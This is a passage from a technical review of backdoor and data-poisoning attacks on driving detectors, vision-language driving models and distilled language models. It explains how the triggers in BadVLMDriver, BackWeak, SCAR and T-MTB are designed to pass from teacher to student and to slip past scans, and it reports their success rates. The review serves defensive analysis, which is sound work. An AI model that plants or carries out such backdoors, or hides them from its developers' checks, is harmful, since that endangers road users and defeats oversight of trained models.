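Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues (2026), in *MOBA*, replaced the bulky object with a small sign in the rear window that looks like an ordinary sticker but reflects lidar strongly. Their attacker poisons a public dataset without knowing anything about the victim's model except the wavelength of the lidar, which manufacturers publish. In the poisoned frames, simulated points stand in for the sign, and the car's box is either much too small or missing. They trained the detectors on KITTI, a public driving dataset, and tested them on about 500 of their own recordings of a real sign.

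Chaturvedi and colleagues report a success rate of 93.5 percent. The rate was between 90 and 94 percent on three lidar detectors, while two earlier lidar attacks, adapted to use the same sign, reached only 34 to 50 percent. The detectors kept a mean AP of about 90 percent on ordinary data. For the shrinking attack, however, success means the proportion by which the boxes shrink, not the share of cars affected. The version that deletes boxes is easier to interpret, and it made 95 percent of the boxes vanish from VoxelNet's output. The main paper describes the poisoned share of the data only as small, so the attack's efficiency is hard to compare with that of the others.

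Chaturvedi and colleagues attribute the result to their model of how the sign's material reflects light, but their tests only partly support this. The success rate was 95.9 percent when the simulated points had the modeled reflection strengths, 91.8 percent when the strengths were random, and 81.6 percent when there were none. Lidar normally gets few returns from a rear window, so a dense patch of points there is probably a strong signal by itself. The refinement networks in Waymo's 2021 offboard labeling pipeline ignored reflection strength, but they could still respond to a patch of points that stands out by its position and density.

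In *ShrinkBox*, Shahzad, Hanif and colleagues (2025) attacked camera detectors with poisoned labels that a reviewer might overlook. Cheap driver-assistance systems can estimate a car's distance from the size of its 2D box in the image, so a smaller box makes the car seem farther away. In the poisoned images, a patch covers the middle of a car, and the car's box is shrunk just enough to add five meters to the estimate. They poisoned 4 percent of the suitable car boxes in KITTI, and the real-time detector YOLOv9m then produced the shrunken box 96 percent of the time when the patch was present. On ordinary images, the average error in estimated distance stayed close to the normal 1.6 meters or so. On patched cars, it was at least 5 meters for every detector on which the attack succeeded at least 95 percent of the time. The largest error, 5.5 meters, came from a detector trained with half of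 the suitable boxes poisoned.

The attack is probably less stealthy than the paper claims. By the formula that Shahzad and colleagues fitted, adding five meters to a car's distance requires its box to lose at least a third of its height if the car is 10 meters away, but only about a tenth if it is 50 meters away. A reviewer could easily miss the change to the far car but should catch the change to the near one, and timely warnings matter most for near cars. The 96 percent also excludes any car for which the detector's box overlapped the shrunken box by less than 0.6.

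A shrunken 3D box would still move the car's nearest surface, though not by five meters, because lidar measures distance directly. If a box for a 4.5-meter car loses 30 percent of its length and keeps the same center, the car's rear bumper appears about 70 centimeters too far away. As with a shifted box, refinement might correct this if its own training labels were clean.

### Correct labels in the seed set

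In all of these attacks the label contradicts the recording, so a careful reviewer could catch them. Han and colleagues also built a version that survives a visual check. Lane detectors take small images, so training software shrinks each photograph first. They altered photographs so that, for example, the full-size version showed a right-hand bend without cones, while the shrunken version showed a left-hand bend with cones. The label matched the full-size photograph, so a reviewer would approve it, but it was wrong for the image the network trained on. Detectors trained on this data were off by 21 to 35 degrees when the cones appeared, and otherwise about as accurate as detectors trained on clean data. In a test with real cones, a small unmanned vehicle mistook a right-hand bend for a left-hand one and hit the trees beside the road.

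The attacker has to know which method the software uses to shrink images, but only a few are common, so Han and colleagues suggest preparing poisoned images for each. A stricter requirement is that the attacker edit the image files directly, because nobody can arrange a real street to have this effect. The trick also has no obvious equivalent for lidar. A company that reviews images at the size its network receives would find the manipulation.

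In *Mirage*, Parsons and Li (2026) poisoned training data while keeping the labels correct throughout. They trained a stand-in detector on nuScenes, then on the cars in KITTI, and used it to design a cluster of 250 lidar points that maximized its confidence that it had found a car. They added this cluster to a small number of cars in the training data, leaving the cars' boxes and class labels unchanged. A detector trained on this data may report a car when the cluster appears on a pedestrian or cyclist.

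With a poisoning rate of 0.5 percent, PointPillars misclassified 73 percent of the pedestrians and cyclists that carried the cluster, and Parsons and Li report that its ordinary accuracy stayed close to a clean detector's. Some went undetected instead, and in some frames false cars appeared elsewhere. The stand-in had a quite different design from PointPillars, so the attacker did not need to know which detector the victim used. But Parsons and Li added the points by computer and did not build a physical object, and they say it is an open question whether the attack would work on a real street.

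Parsons and Li argue that companies that collect and label their own data leave an attacker no natural way to change the labels. This is mostly right for outsiders, though a company with a thousand labelers still has to trust them. Correctly labeled poison therefore matters more for a company like Waymo or Tesla than older attacks that change labels. The company controls the labels in its seed set, but it has much less control over what is on the street when its cars drive past.

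The amount of poison an attacker needs depends on the size of the seed set. Waymo trained its 2021 teacher on about 15,000 frames. The lowest poisoning rate that Zhang and colleagues tested, 2 percent, would be 300 of those frames, or 30 seconds of driving. Thirty seconds from a single drive would probably not be enough, because neighboring frames are nearly identical. Waymo used 600,000 human-labeled clips for STELLAR, and 2 percent of a seed set that large is 12,000 clips, which would be very hard for an outsider to supply.

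### Teachers from outside

A developer without hundreds of thousands of labeled clips may adopt someone else's teacher, along with any fault that its maker or a later owner has put in it. VESPA, for example, relies on Grounding DINO, an open-vocabulary detector, which means that it takes text prompts. Raj and Arora (2025) describe *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning* as the first study of backdoors in such detectors.

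In Raj and Arora's scenario, a user has a few hundred labeled images and hires an outsider to adapt Grounding DINO to them. The outsider uses prompt tuning, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and learns a small set of extra vectors that go into the model alongside the image and the text. A dishonest outsider can train these vectors so that the model detects objects correctly in ordinary images but misclassifies or misses any object that carries a certain patch. The training also adjusts the patch, which starts large and gradually shrinks. They report high success rates for both kinds of error, on Grounding DINO and on a similar model, GLIP. The tuned model was also more accurate than the original on the user's ordinary images, so the user would see only an improvement.

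This attack would not affect VESPA as described, because VESPA uses the public model with plain words as prompts. It would affect a company that bought a version tuned for driving. Since the original weights don't change, deleting the extra vectors should remove the backdoor, along with the improvement from tuning. A backdoor in the weights themselves would be harder to remove. Raj and Arora consider it impractical to plant one by poisoning the huge datasets used to pretrain these detectors, but they cite earlier work that did this to CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text. They also cite work that planted backdoors in CLIP through malicious fine-tuning. Those studies tested classification, not detection.

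Raj and Arora's outsider also tampers with the model during training. A company that trains its own teacher faces the same risk if it uses a cloud training service, and Zhang and colleagues mention dishonest employees of such services as possible attackers. Whoever controls the training job can mix in poisoned examples while it runs. The stored seed set stays clean, so checking its labels won't reveal the attack. The attacker can also keep adjusting the training until the model's ordinary scores look right, which someone who only supplies data can't do.

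Vision-language models that reason about driving could also serve as teachers. In *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models*, Ni, Ye and colleagues (2024) developed BadVLMDriver, an attack in which the company that supplies the model is the attacker. The model recommends an action based on a camera image. Ni and colleagues used image-editing software to add a trigger object, such as a balloon or a football, to 3,000 driving images. They used a language model to change each recommended action to sudden braking or acceleration, while keeping the rest of the explanation. They then fine-tuned two public models on these examples and the unedited originals.

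With five trigger objects and two actions, the attack succeeded on between 57 and 90 percent of the edited test images. At most 3.7 percent of ordinary images set off the planted action. On real photographs of cones, balloons and footballs, success ranged from 65 to 92 percent. The paper emphasizes the 92 percent figure, which is for sudden acceleration toward a person holding a red balloon. Accuracy on a standard test of questions about images fell only from 79.8 to about 79.6 percent. Without the unedited originals, the models recommended the planted action for at least 96 percent of ordinary images, which testing would have revealed.

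Ni and colleagues weakened the backdoor in one of the models by fine-tuning it on clean driving images. With 3,000 images, the attack's success rate fell to nearly zero in some cases. A developer who adapts an outside teacher to its own footage may therefore remove a backdoor without knowing it was there, but using the teacher unchanged leaves any backdoor in place.

The models attacked in BadVLMDriver give driving advice, and Ni and colleagues did not use them to label data. But the labels that Alpamayo 2 Super writes, short explanations of driving decisions, are very similar in form to the output their attack corrupted. A labeler with such a backdoor could write a fluent, plausible explanation for the wrong action, and a student model would learn from it. NVIDIA recommends the same model as a teacher, as a critic for evaluating other models and as a tool for selecting data, so one backdoor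 could affect all three uses. Its labeling software would make this worse, because when a clip has no record of where the car went next, the developer can have the model predict a path and then label the clip as if the car had taken it. A path corrupted by a backdoor would then enter the label as an observed fact.

None of this implies that NVIDIA's own weights contain a backdoor. The license permits modified copies, and one from a less careful or less honest source is probably the greater risk. NVIDIA suggests using the 2D boxes in its labels for human review and automatic checks. Those would help if the explanation cited an object that wasn't there, but less if it correctly identified a balloon and then recommended acceleration.

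### Why an offboard teacher is a different target

These experiments attacked lane detectors, object detectors that work on one frame at a time, and general vision-language models. None attacked a large offboard teacher that processes a whole recording, so how much of this carries over to a system like Waymo's can only be inferred. Some features of such a system should make an attack harder.

If a trigger corrupts only the lidar data, a camera could in principle correct the error. Chaturvedi and colleagues tested this with MVX-Net, a detector that combines lidar and camera data. They altered only the lidar data in the poisoned training examples, and the attack still succeeded 95.9 percent of the time. The poisoned examples paired camera images of cars with labels that gave the wrong size, so the network learned to disregard the camera whenever the trigger was present. An extra sensor therefore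 gives little protection if one network learns from all the sensors and from the same wrong labels. Separate detectors for each sensor, trained on different data, would be a better safeguard.

Long recordings give more protection, at least against missing boxes. Zhang and colleagues' detector missed the sedan in 96 percent of 187 frames and found it in about seven. That would be a nearly total failure for a car on the road, but in an offboard pipeline, seven detections may be enough for tracking to restore many of the missing boxes. Tracking would not help against a wrong class or a shrunken box that appears in 96 percent of the frames, because it would probably treat the other 4 percent as the errors.

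Companies also check a seed set more carefully than fleet footage, since it is small and everything else depends on it. It is unclear how well these checks would work. Zhang and colleagues built a stealthier version of their attack in which the ball sits on clusters of points that a detector treats like cars but that don't look like cars to a person. They asked 50 people, recruited online, to mark the vehicles in poisoned lidar frames, and only 13.5 percent of the responses identified the fake ones. Professional labelers with matching camera images would be more likely to notice that the points have no visible source, but they wouldn't add a box, because no car is there.

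The attacker also can't check whether the backdoor worked, or adjust the trigger if it didn't, when the teacher is a company's offboard model that never leaves its data center. By contrast, anyone can buy a car and test how it reacts to a sign or a bag on a roof. If the teacher is a public model, the attacker can test it too.

Other features make the teacher an easier or more rewarding target. A corrupted onboard detector affects the cars that run it, and the company may replace it in the next update. A corrupted teacher can keep producing wrong labels for years, for each new detector and possibly for the company's prediction and planning models, although the students trained on those labels may not inherit the fault.

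A larger teacher may also be easier to poison. In Shahzad and colleagues' experiments, larger detectors learned the backdoor from fewer examples. With 1 percent of the suitable boxes poisoned, the attack succeeded 31 percent of the time on the smallest YOLOv10 model and 87 percent on the medium one. They think larger models have more capacity to learn rare associations, including the planted one. Their largest model had 20 million parameters, while Waymo's largest STELLAR model has 483 million, so applying this result to a teacher of that size is a long extrapolation. The gap between large and small models closed as the poisoning rate rose, which suggests that size matters most when the attacker can corrupt only a few examples.

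Finally, a teacher's failures are easy to overlook. If a car misses a van, it may brake late or hit it, and someone will then examine the recording. The same error by a teacher in a data center leaves out one box among millions, and nothing prompts anyone to check.

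## When a student detector inherits its teacher's backdoor

A backdoor in an offboard teacher reaches the vehicle only if the onboard student detector learns it too. The student never receives the teacher's weights, so it can learn the backdoor only from the teacher's outputs on the transfer set. Whether this is possible depends on what the training loss compares and on which inputs.

### The distillation loss

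The loss is the number that training tries to make small. For a classifier, the usual distillation loss compares the student both with the true label and with the teacher. Wang and Zhao (2025), in *BackWeak*, give it in this form for an input x with true label y:

L(x) = (1 − α) · CE(y, S(x, 1)) + α · τ² · KL(T(x, τ) ‖ S(x, τ))

S(x, τ) and T(x, τ) are the class probabilities that the student and the teacher assign to x. CE, the cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the student gives the true class. CE is 0.01 if that probability is 99 percent and 0.69 if it is 50 percent. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures the gap between the teacher's and the student's probabilities, and is zero only when they match. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the teacher's probabilities influence the loss.

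The temperature τ softens the probabilities. The network gives each class a raw score, divides the scores by τ, takes the exponential of each, and divides by the total so that the probabilities add to one. Suppose a teacher's raw scores are 8 for vehicle, 2 for pedestrian and 1 for cyclist. At τ = 1 the probabilities are 99.7, 0.2 and 0.1 percent. At τ = 5 they are 65, 19 and 16 percent, which gives the student much more information about how the teacher ranks the wrong answers. The factor τ² keeps the teacher's part of the training signal at a similar strength as the temperature changes.

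Most fleet footage has no human label y. With soft labels, α is then 1 and the student learns from the teacher alone. With hard labels, the teacher's top class ŷ replaces the true label, and the loss is CE(ŷ, S(x, 1)). A detector's loss also has a term for errors in the box's position, size and heading.

The weight α matters when the teacher and the true label conflict. Suppose a van carries a trigger and the backdoored teacher predicts with certainty that nothing is there. At τ = 1, the loss is smallest when the student gives "nothing" a probability of α. With α = 0.5, the student learns to give "nothing" and "van" equal probability. On auto-labeled footage, where α is 1, it learns to predict "nothing" with the same certainty as the teacher.

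### When the labels can carry a backdoor

The training loss is the sum of L(x) over the transfer set. If a backdoored teacher gives the same outputs as a clean one whenever the trigger is absent, and the trigger never occurs in the transfer set, both teachers produce the same labels for every example. The loss is then the same for any student, so the same training run produces the same student from either teacher, and the student does not inherit the backdoor.

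A trigger missing from the transfer set should therefore have no effect on the student, with two exceptions. First, the backdoor may change the teacher's outputs on ordinary inputs, if only slightly, and the student may learn the backdoor from those changes. Second, the trigger may fool any student, including one with a clean teacher, in which case the student hasn't inherited anything. Most of the disagreement in this research is about these two exceptions.

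Liu, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *INK*, tested the basic prediction on image classifiers. They assumed that a developer trains the teacher on a large image collection that an attacker may have poisoned, then distills it on a trusted collection that the attacker can't touch. The teacher was PreActResNet-18, a mid-sized image network. They distilled it in four settings: with the same network design and dataset, with a different student design (GoogLeNet), with a different dataset (CINIC-10), and for a slightly different task. The images came from CIFAR-10, which has tiny photographs in ten classes, and GTSRB, which has German traffic signs in 43 classes. They did not run the different-dataset setting on GTSRB.

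Liu and colleagues first tried four earlier attacks whose triggers are subtle artificial changes to an image. These attacks worked on 79 to 99 percent of triggered images in the teachers, but on only 0.1 to 3.5 percent in the students in every setting. This drop is why some researchers treat distillation on trusted data as a defense.

The INK backdoor survived the transfer from teacher to student because its trigger is high contrast, which occurs in any large set of photographs. Some of the trusted images were already high in contrast, so the teacher mislabeled them and the student learned from the mistakes. In one version of the attack, the attacker relabels the 1 percent of training images with the highest contrast. In another, the labels stay correct and the attacker alters a few hundred images. Increasing a picture's contrast later sets off the backdoor. This worked 96 to 99.7 percent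 of the time on the teachers and 85 to 100 percent of the time on the students, traffic signs included.

INK therefore confirms the condition. It also shows a difficulty for the attacker, because a trigger common enough to survive distillation also makes the teacher wrong on ordinary images. The damage in INK was small, with the teacher's accuracy within a percentage point of teachers with older backdoors. But a developer who compared the teacher's labels with human ones and sorted the errors by image contrast would probably see the pattern at once.

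### Backdoors that leak into ordinary outputs

Wang and Zhao wanted a backdoor that passes to the student even though the trigger never appears in the transfer set. They split the training images of each dataset, CIFAR-10 and a 50-class sample of ImageNet, in half. The attacker trained a teacher on one half, and the victim distilled it on the other. The teacher was a ResNet-34, and the students were three smaller networks of different designs. The victim trained the student to match the teacher's outputs (as in the loss above), its internal features, or the relations it computes between images. The attacker controlled the teacher's training but knew nothing about the student.

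The trigger was a faint pattern spread over the whole image, which Wang and Zhao designed to have almost no effect on a clean model. They first trained the teacher normally, then trained it further on images with the pattern, using very small adjustments to its weights. They ran the same tests on their own version of an older attack, ADBA, and put each trigger on clean students as well:

| Attack and images | Success on teacher | Success on students | Same trigger on clean students | Students' accuracy on ordinary images | Clean students' accuracy |
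|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BackWeak, CIFAR-10 | 99.97% | 61–99.9% | 3–5% | 85–91% | 87–91% |
| BackWeak, ImageNet sample | 99.9% | 70–99% | 2–4% | 63–76% | 65–77% |
| ADBA, CIFAR-10 | 98% | 90–97% | 85–97% | 73–81% | 87–91% |
| ADBA, ImageNet sample | 90% | 54–96% | about 1% | 14–54% | 65–77% |

In BackWeak, students learned a real backdoor from images that never contained the trigger. Students of the backdoored teacher usually responded to the trigger, while a clean student almost never did. This happened in the output-matching runs even though true labels made up half the loss.

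The most informative experiment varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. When Wang and Zhao planted the backdoor at the ordinary rate, it worked on every triggered image for the teacher but on only about 4 percent for the students. At a hundredth of that rate, it worked on 97 to 99 percent for the students. They suppose that large updates produce a narrow rule about the trigger, separate from the rest of the network's behavior, while small updates spread the association through the features the network uses for ordinary images, which slightly shifts its outputs on those images too.

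Their accuracy figures fit this explanation. On ordinary images, the clean teacher scored 90.6 percent, a teacher with the backdoor planted at the ordinary rate scored 91.2 percent, and the teacher whose backdoor students inherited scored 87.2 percent. A teacher whose backdoor can pass through clean data has to differ from a clean teacher on that data, and here its accuracy was three or four points lower. A company with an earlier version of the same teacher might notice the drop, but it would be harder to notice in a model from outside with no clean version to compare.

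BackWeak also requires the attacker to control the teacher's training, as an insider or a supplier of ready-made weights does. Someone who can only slip mislabeled recordings into the seed set doesn't choose the learning rate, and is closer to the attackers in three of the four older attacks that Liu and colleagues saw disappear. But developers often adapt a pretrained model to their own data with small adjustments, and if that data were poisoned, they would roughly recreate BackWeak's conditions by accident. However, Wang and Zhao poisoned at least a tenth of the attacker's images, far more than an outsider could add to a seed set.

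An attacker can't use a faint pattern over a whole image on a street, because nobody can alter every pixel that a car's camera records. Wang and Zhao also tested a plain white square, 5 pixels wide on a 32-pixel-wide image, which is closer to something one could stick on a van. The student models responded to it 75 to 91 percent of the time, depending on the distillation method. This is their most relevant result for physical objects, but it comes from one dataset and one student design.

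### Triggers that need no backdoor

*Anti-Distillation Backdoor Attacks* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2021), an early study of backdoors that pass from teacher to student, presents an attack called ADBA. The researchers were concerned that developers download teachers from public platforms that do little vetting. To make the backdoor carry over to the student, the attacker distills a stand-in student alongside the teacher and adjusts the trigger until it works on both.

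Wang and Zhao found that, on CIFAR-10, ADBA's trigger fooled clean students 85 to 97 percent of the time. The trigger had become an adversarial perturbation, a pattern computed to push an unpoisoned network toward a chosen answer. It fooled students of the backdoored teacher about as often, so its high success rate on them was almost no evidence that they had inherited a backdoor. On the ImageNet sample, where the trigger had no effect on clean models, ADBA did plant a backdoor, but it ruined the models. The teacher's accuracy fell from 74 to 27 percent, so no developer would have used it.

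*Taught Well Learned Ill* (2025) describes a backdoor that is dormant in the teacher and becomes active only in students distilled from it, even when the distillation data is clean. The backdoor is meant to pass the scan a developer may run on a third-party teacher before using it. The attack, called SCAR, solves two nested optimization problems. The inner one simulates the victim's distillation, and the outer one adjusts the teacher so that the simulated student responds to the trigger while the teacher doesn't.

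Wang and Zhao argue that SCAR mostly hides an adversarial perturbation. They built a simplified version, which optimizes a pattern to fool clean models and then trains the teacher to ignore it. The teacher responded to the pattern about 1.5 percent of the time. Its students responded 84 to 88 percent of the time to the strongest pattern, which also fooled the clean teacher at nearly the same rate. When the pattern was weak enough to be nearly harmless to clean models, the students responded less than 5 percent of the time. On this account, the students respond because they share the usual weakness of image networks, not because they learned anything from the attacker, and the teacher resists only because it was trained to ignore that pattern.

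Wang and Zhao's criticism calls for some caution. Ge and colleagues had not released their code, so Wang and Zhao wrote their own version of ADBA and gave it a fainter trigger than the original's main tests used. Their simplified SCAR leaves out the simulated student, which the SCAR paper describes as essential. They were also promoting a rival method. Still, testing the trigger on clean models takes little work, and a study of inherited backdoors is hard to interpret without that test.

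The distinction also matters for driving, because an attacker gains nothing by corrupting the teacher if a printed pattern already makes every detector miss a van. A developer defends against such a pattern by making the detector robust to it, and replacing the teacher wouldn't help. One lesson from SCAR survives the criticism, which is that a teacher may pass every test for a trigger while its students fail the same tests, so a developer has to test the students too.

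### What language models add

Researchers have run more of these experiments on language models, which produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In this setting, the student usually learns to match the teacher's probabilities for the next token. The transfer set is a collection of prompts, and a typical trigger is an odd word or phrase in the prompt.

De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, distilled each of six backdoored versions of Llama 2, an open language model from Meta, into a clean Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. The transfer set was Alpaca, a popular public set of instructions. Each trigger made its teacher answer harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. The teachers answered 10 to 93 percent of the triggered requests, and the students answered less than 6 percent. Half of the students were no more likely to answer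 harmful requests with the trigger than without it. The trigger words occurred in only about 1 percent of the Alpaca instructions, because the attackers had chosen rare words so that the backdoor wouldn't be set off by accident.

De Muri and colleagues then built a trigger, T-MTB, out of several common words that seldom occur together. Each word alone makes the teacher slightly more likely to produce the planted behavior, but the effect is too small to notice in its answers. The student learns this tendency from thousands of prompts that contain one of the words. On the Llama 2 pair, with Alpaca as the transfer set, students complied with 25 percent of harmful requests with the trigger and 5 percent without it. When the planted behavior was answering in French, students did so 63 percent of the time with the trigger and 2 percent without it.

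The paper reports a success rate of up to about 60 percent, but some of the high rates are weak evidence that the student inherited the backdoor. A Qwen student complied with 63 percent of triggered harmful requests, but also with 45 percent of untriggered ones, so distillation had mostly damaged its safety training rather than passing on the backdoor. A Mistral student of a Llama teacher complied about equally often with and without the trigger.

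To check the explanation, De Muri and colleagues removed every prompt containing any of the trigger words from Alpaca, then restored them in stages. The backdoor transferred more strongly as they restored more prompts, and most of the effect came from prompts containing exactly one trigger word. The attacker needs a good guess about the transfer set, although triggers chosen for one general-purpose set often worked on another.

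Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, asked whether a student that shows the behavior has the same backdoor as its teacher. Their trigger was a rare two-letter string that made the model refuse an ordinary request. They used three model families and a transfer set of 3,000 prompts. They also tested six other two-letter strings to see whether a model responded to the exact trigger or to any odd string.

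When the transfer set contained no triggered prompts, no student responded more to the trigger than to the other strings. When 5 percent of the prompts (150) ended with the trigger, the students refused 95 to 97 percent of the time. In the Qwen family, 2 percent was not enough to transfer the backdoor. Sumit and colleagues then trained students on the same prompts without a teacher, using the fixed refusal for triggered prompts and human-written answers for the rest. In two of the three families, these students learned the backdoor almost as well, so the triggered examples mattered more than the teacher.

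The students' backdoors also responded to inputs at different rates than their teachers' did. Gemma teachers that had learned the trigger at the end of a prompt also responded to it in the middle, at rates of 44, 84 and 89 percent in three runs. Their students, which had seen it only at the end, responded to it in the middle 10 to 14 percent of the time. When the trigger appeared at random positions, Gemma students refused less often than their teachers on the exact string and more often on incorrect strings. Testing a teacher therefore gives only a rough idea of which inputs will activate its student's backdoor.

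*On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (Fu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examines a newer training method in which the student writes its own answers and the teacher scores each token, so training concentrates on what the student does. When 0.5 percent of training prompts contained the trigger, students showed the planted behavior on 32 to 72 percent of triggered prompts, depending on the models. At 2 percent, a Llama student reached 89 percent. Three conventional methods, which train on the teacher's finished answers, gave 53 to 62 percent at the same exposure.

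Fu and colleagues also tested how the backdoor passes from teacher to student. They blended the teacher's probabilities for a triggered prompt with those for the same prompt without the trigger, and used the blend for both. The student then behaved almost identically with and without the trigger. This showed that the student had learned the backdoor from the difference between the teacher's outputs on the two kinds of prompt, as the loss implies.

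The two 2026 studies got different results at 2 percent exposure. Fu and colleagues found a strong effect with conventional distillation, while Sumit and colleagues found none in the one family they tested at that level. The studies used different triggers, planted behaviors and models, so there is no reason to expect a common threshold, and a driving company can't use either figure to determine how many triggered clips would be too many.

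### Wrong labels on clean inputs

In INK and most of the language-model tests, the student saw all or part of the trigger. A harder case is a transfer set in which every input is clean and only the labels are wrong. Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) showed in *Label Poisoning is All You Need* that this can be enough to plant a backdoor. Their attack, FLIP, changes some of the training labels but none of the images. With 2 percent of CIFAR-10's labels changed, the resulting classifier followed the trigger 99.4 percent of the time and lost 1.8 points of ordinary accuracy.

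In FLIP, the attacker trains models on an ordinary poisoned dataset, in which images contain the trigger, and records how the weights change during training. The attacker then searches for wrong labels that, when assigned to clean images, push a new model's weights in nearly the same direction. Because the images are clean, the wrong labels look like ordinary labeling mistakes. The trigger never appears in the victim's data, but the mislabeled images apparently share enough features with it for the model to learn the backdoor.

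FLIP also has a version for distillation, in which the attacker supplies soft labels. This gives the attacker more flexibility, because small changes to the label probabilities of many images can have the same effect as a few flipped labels. Both versions fit a strict statement of the condition above, that a transfer set without the trigger protects the student only if the teacher's labels on it match those a clean teacher would have produced.

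FLIP would be hard to carry out through a driving company's teacher model because the attacker chooses labels for specific, known images. A backdoored teacher labels new footage, and nobody has shown a network that would produce a FLIP-style pattern of errors on data it has never seen. The realistic attacker is someone who can edit the label files after the teacher writes them and before the student trains on them. That person would not need access to the teacher, and checking the teacher would not reveal the attack.

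Subliminal learning can pass a teacher's trait to a student even when the labels contain no mistakes. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, gave a language model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that wasn't a plain number sequence and trained another copy of the original model on the rest. When asked for its favorite animal, the student named the owl about 12 percent of the time before this training and more than 60 percent of the time afterward.

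The effect depends on the teacher and student starting from the same model. When Cloud and colleagues used a student with a different base model, the preference mostly failed to transfer. Sumit and colleagues also give a shared base model as a condition, and their own teachers and students didn't share one. Cloud and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for the condition. If a teacher and student start with identical weights and the teacher takes one small training step, then training the student to match the teacher's outputs, on any inputs, can't move the student's weights away from the teacher's. It usually moves them closer, and the student picks up some of the teacher's other behavior.

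In a test of subliminal learning on handwritten digits, a student image classifier was trained only to match extra, meaningless teacher outputs on images of random noise. It could then recognize more than half of real digits correctly. This failed when the student and teacher had different starting weights. BackWeak's students had different architectures from the teacher, so they can't have started with the same weights, and subliminal learning in this sense is unlikely to explain BackWeak's result.

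The experiments with owls and digits give a developer a reason to ask where the student's weights came from, though they aren't enough to conclude that a backdoor triggered by striped panels would pass through ordinary driving footage. The smallest STELLAR model can't share starting weights with the larger model that taught it, because the two have different numbers of weights. But a teacher and student would share starting weights if a company fine-tuned both from one pretrained image network, or trained each year's detector from the same base as the teacher.

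### What carries over to driving detectors

All of these distillation experiments used image classifiers or language models, and most of the evidence about sensor data comes from classifiers that assign one class to each small image. A 3D detector's output is far more complex, so applying these results to driving requires inference, and some of the inferences are better supported than others.

The case for inheritance is strongest when the trigger occurs in the transfer set. If a teacher omits every van with a striped panel and the fleet has recorded such vans, the student's training data looks like a dataset from which an attacker deleted those boxes. Zhang and colleagues trained lidar detectors on data of that kind, and the detectors learned to miss cars with the trigger. The number of missing boxes differs, though, because tracking may restore some of them and the trigger may be rare in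 the footage.

#### Boxes and heatmaps

When the trigger is present, ordinary box labels are enough to pass the teacher's backdoor to the student. Similarly, in Fu and colleagues' language-model tests, students that learned only from the teacher's finished text, without its probabilities, still showed the planted behavior 57 percent of the time.

When the trigger is absent, the form of the label probably matters a great deal. Suppose a clean teacher would score an ordinary van at 0.91 and a BackWeak-style teacher scores it at 0.88. Both scores pass a filter set at 0.3, so a student trained on boxes receives the same "vehicle" box from either teacher, which removes most of the difference between them. A student trained on heatmaps, as STELLAR's was, has to reproduce the 0.88, and over millions of vans such differences might add up to a backdoor. STELLAR's student finished its training on human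 labels, which might weaken any backdoor it had inherited.

A 3D box, however, isn't a completely hard label, because its seven numbers are continuous. A teacher that places ordinary vans two centimeters too far forward passes on that shift however strict the filter is. So box positions and sizes could carry a leak even when all the classes are right. It is an open question whether that would be enough to teach a student to shrink or move a triggered van's box, since the classifiers in the experiments didn't output positions or sizes.

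#### Sensors and network designs

A student can only learn to respond to what its own sensors record. The reflective sign in the MOBA attack looks like a plain sticker to a camera. If a lidar teacher gives cars with this sign a shrunken box, a camera-only student's training data will have shrunken boxes on some cars with stickers and normal boxes on most. The student would probably learn a weak and unreliable version of the fault, or become slightly worse at sizing cars with stickers. A cargo bag on a roof is obvious to every sensor, so giving the student different sensors from the teacher doesn't protect against that trigger.

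Hindsight creates a similar mismatch. An offboard teacher might respond to a trigger that comes into view five seconds after the frame it is labeling. The student has no access to those five seconds, so it would see no cause for the wrong labels. They would add noise to its training, but it can't learn the trigger from them.

Giving the student a different network design from its teacher's offers less protection. The INK backdoor passed from a PreActResNet-18 teacher to a GoogLeNet student, BackWeak passed to all three student designs tested, and T-MTB's French answers passed from Llama to Mistral. The design still affects how strongly a student learns from bad labels, since Zhang and colleagues' attack worked much better against PIXOR than against VoxelNet.

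#### Triggers already on the road

An attacker who wants the backdoor to pass to a student would do well to follow INK and choose a trigger that fleet cars already record, such as a traffic cone, roof box or ladder. But if a single cone were the trigger, the teacher would mislabel a large share of construction zones, and engineers would soon notice. The trigger in Han and colleagues' lane attack, one upright cone and one on its side, is closer to T-MTB's design. Cones are common, but that arrangement near a lane boundary is rare, though a large fleet would still record it occasionally. Han and colleagues didn't distill their detectors, so it is unknown whether single cones would carry part of the signal to a student, as single words did.

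The language-model evidence applies most directly to teachers that write text, such as NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 Super. The trigger objects in the BadVLMDriver attack include balloons and footballs, which will occasionally appear on residential streets. If a developer distilled a tampered copy of such a model on that footage, a small share of the examples would contain a trigger and the teacher would answer them wrongly, much as in Fu and colleagues' experiments.

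The student's fault may also differ from the teacher's. If the fleet has recorded striped panels only on the backs of vans, the student might miss such vans only from behind, even if the teacher missed them from every side, much as the Gemma students responded only where they had seen the trigger. Engineers who tested the student with a panel on the side of a van would then wrongly conclude that it had no backdoor.

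The way a company selects footage can make triggered examples far more common in its training data than on the road. Motional's method of choosing clips on which its offboard and onboard systems disagree could do this. A backdoored offboard system and a clean onboard detector would disagree on nearly every van with a striped panel, so the method would gather those clips from the whole fleet for the next training set. An attacker can also increase the share of triggered examples by placing altered objects where fleet cars will pass. *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that manipulated transfer images can give a student a backdoor even when the teacher is clean.

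## Poisoned fleet footage and a clean teacher

An attacker who can't tamper with the teacher or edit its labels can still influence what the student learns by changing the footage that the teacher labels. Anyone can leave an object beside a road that fleet cars use, or drive around with one on the roof. Some people can also supply footage, since Tesla's labeling system takes clips from customers' cars and a company that buys recordings has to trust the supplier. Someone who places objects is limited to what a passing car's sensors would pick up, while someone who supplies files can change any pixel or lidar point.

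Poisoned footage might fool the teacher into writing a wrong label, which the student then learns. Or the teacher might label everything correctly while the student learns to rely on the wrong feature, such as a striped panel, to recognize a van. The experiments with correct labels are more worrying for driving because the attacker doesn't have to fool the teacher.

### Wrong labels that spread during training

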